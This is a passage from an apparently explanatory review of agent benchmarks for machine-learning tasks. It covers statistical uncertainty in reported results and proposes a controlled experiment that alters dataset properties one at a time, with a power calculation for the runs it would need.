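A median can also hide failures. Pinchuk takes the median of the first five successful runs in each setting, so a model that crashes half the time can have the same median as one that never crashes. The paper therefore reports success rates separately. Five successful runs can still leave a score very uncertain. In one forecasting task, the middle half of GLM-4.7-Flash's errors ranged from 0.070 to 0.222.

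Results from a few tasks are imprecise. Xin and colleagues ran EurekAgent once on each of seven competitions and won medals in six. If those seven were a random sample of similar competitions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the medal rate would run from 42 to almost 100 per cent. The next-best agent won five medals, so EurekAgent's lead of 14 percentage points is a difference of one medal.

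### A test that would separate the causes

To find out how much of the drop comes from the data, researchers would need to change one property of a dataset at a time. They could begin with an unpublished dataset that agents handle reliably, which would limit contamination, and make several versions of it:

- For an unusual format, they would store the same photographs as NIfTI files.
- For several sources, they would split the data into files with different column names and units.
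- For varying length, they would add random letters to the ends of DNA sequences.
- For mixed modalities, they would write some columns of a table out as text.
- For very large samples, they would enlarge the photographs without adding detail.

The agent, backbone model, hardware, time limit and required output would stay the same in every version. The test cases and their labels would also stay the same, so accuracy could be compared directly across versions without a human leaderboard. An expert would also build a model for each version to confirm that the change had not destroyed useful information. The researchers would record completion and prediction quality separately, to distinguish trouble opening or writing the files from trouble representing the data.

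Five runs of each version would be far too few, because only a fall from five successes to one or none would be statistically significant. Detecting a fall in the completion rate from 95 to 80 per cent, 80 per cent of the time, would take about 75 runs per version. The original and the five altered versions would therefore need 450 runs, or 900 GPU-hours at two hours each, which is half of what MLE-bench uses when run once with its standard settings. Spreading the runs over 15 starting datasets would be better than repeating a single one 75 times, because a result from one dataset might not apply to others.

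None of the benchmarks described so far includes this test in full, although another group may have run it. Huang, Tsoi and colleagues came closest with three versions of a single-cell dataset, but they varied only how inconsistent its labels and values were, and they tested only their own system, HarmonyCell. Kenia and colleagues tested the same agents on two sets of medical tasks, but the sets differed in their images, output format and human comparison group. In BioXArena, the same agents work under the same two-hour limit in nine fields, but the fields differ in their metrics and in how predictable the answers are.
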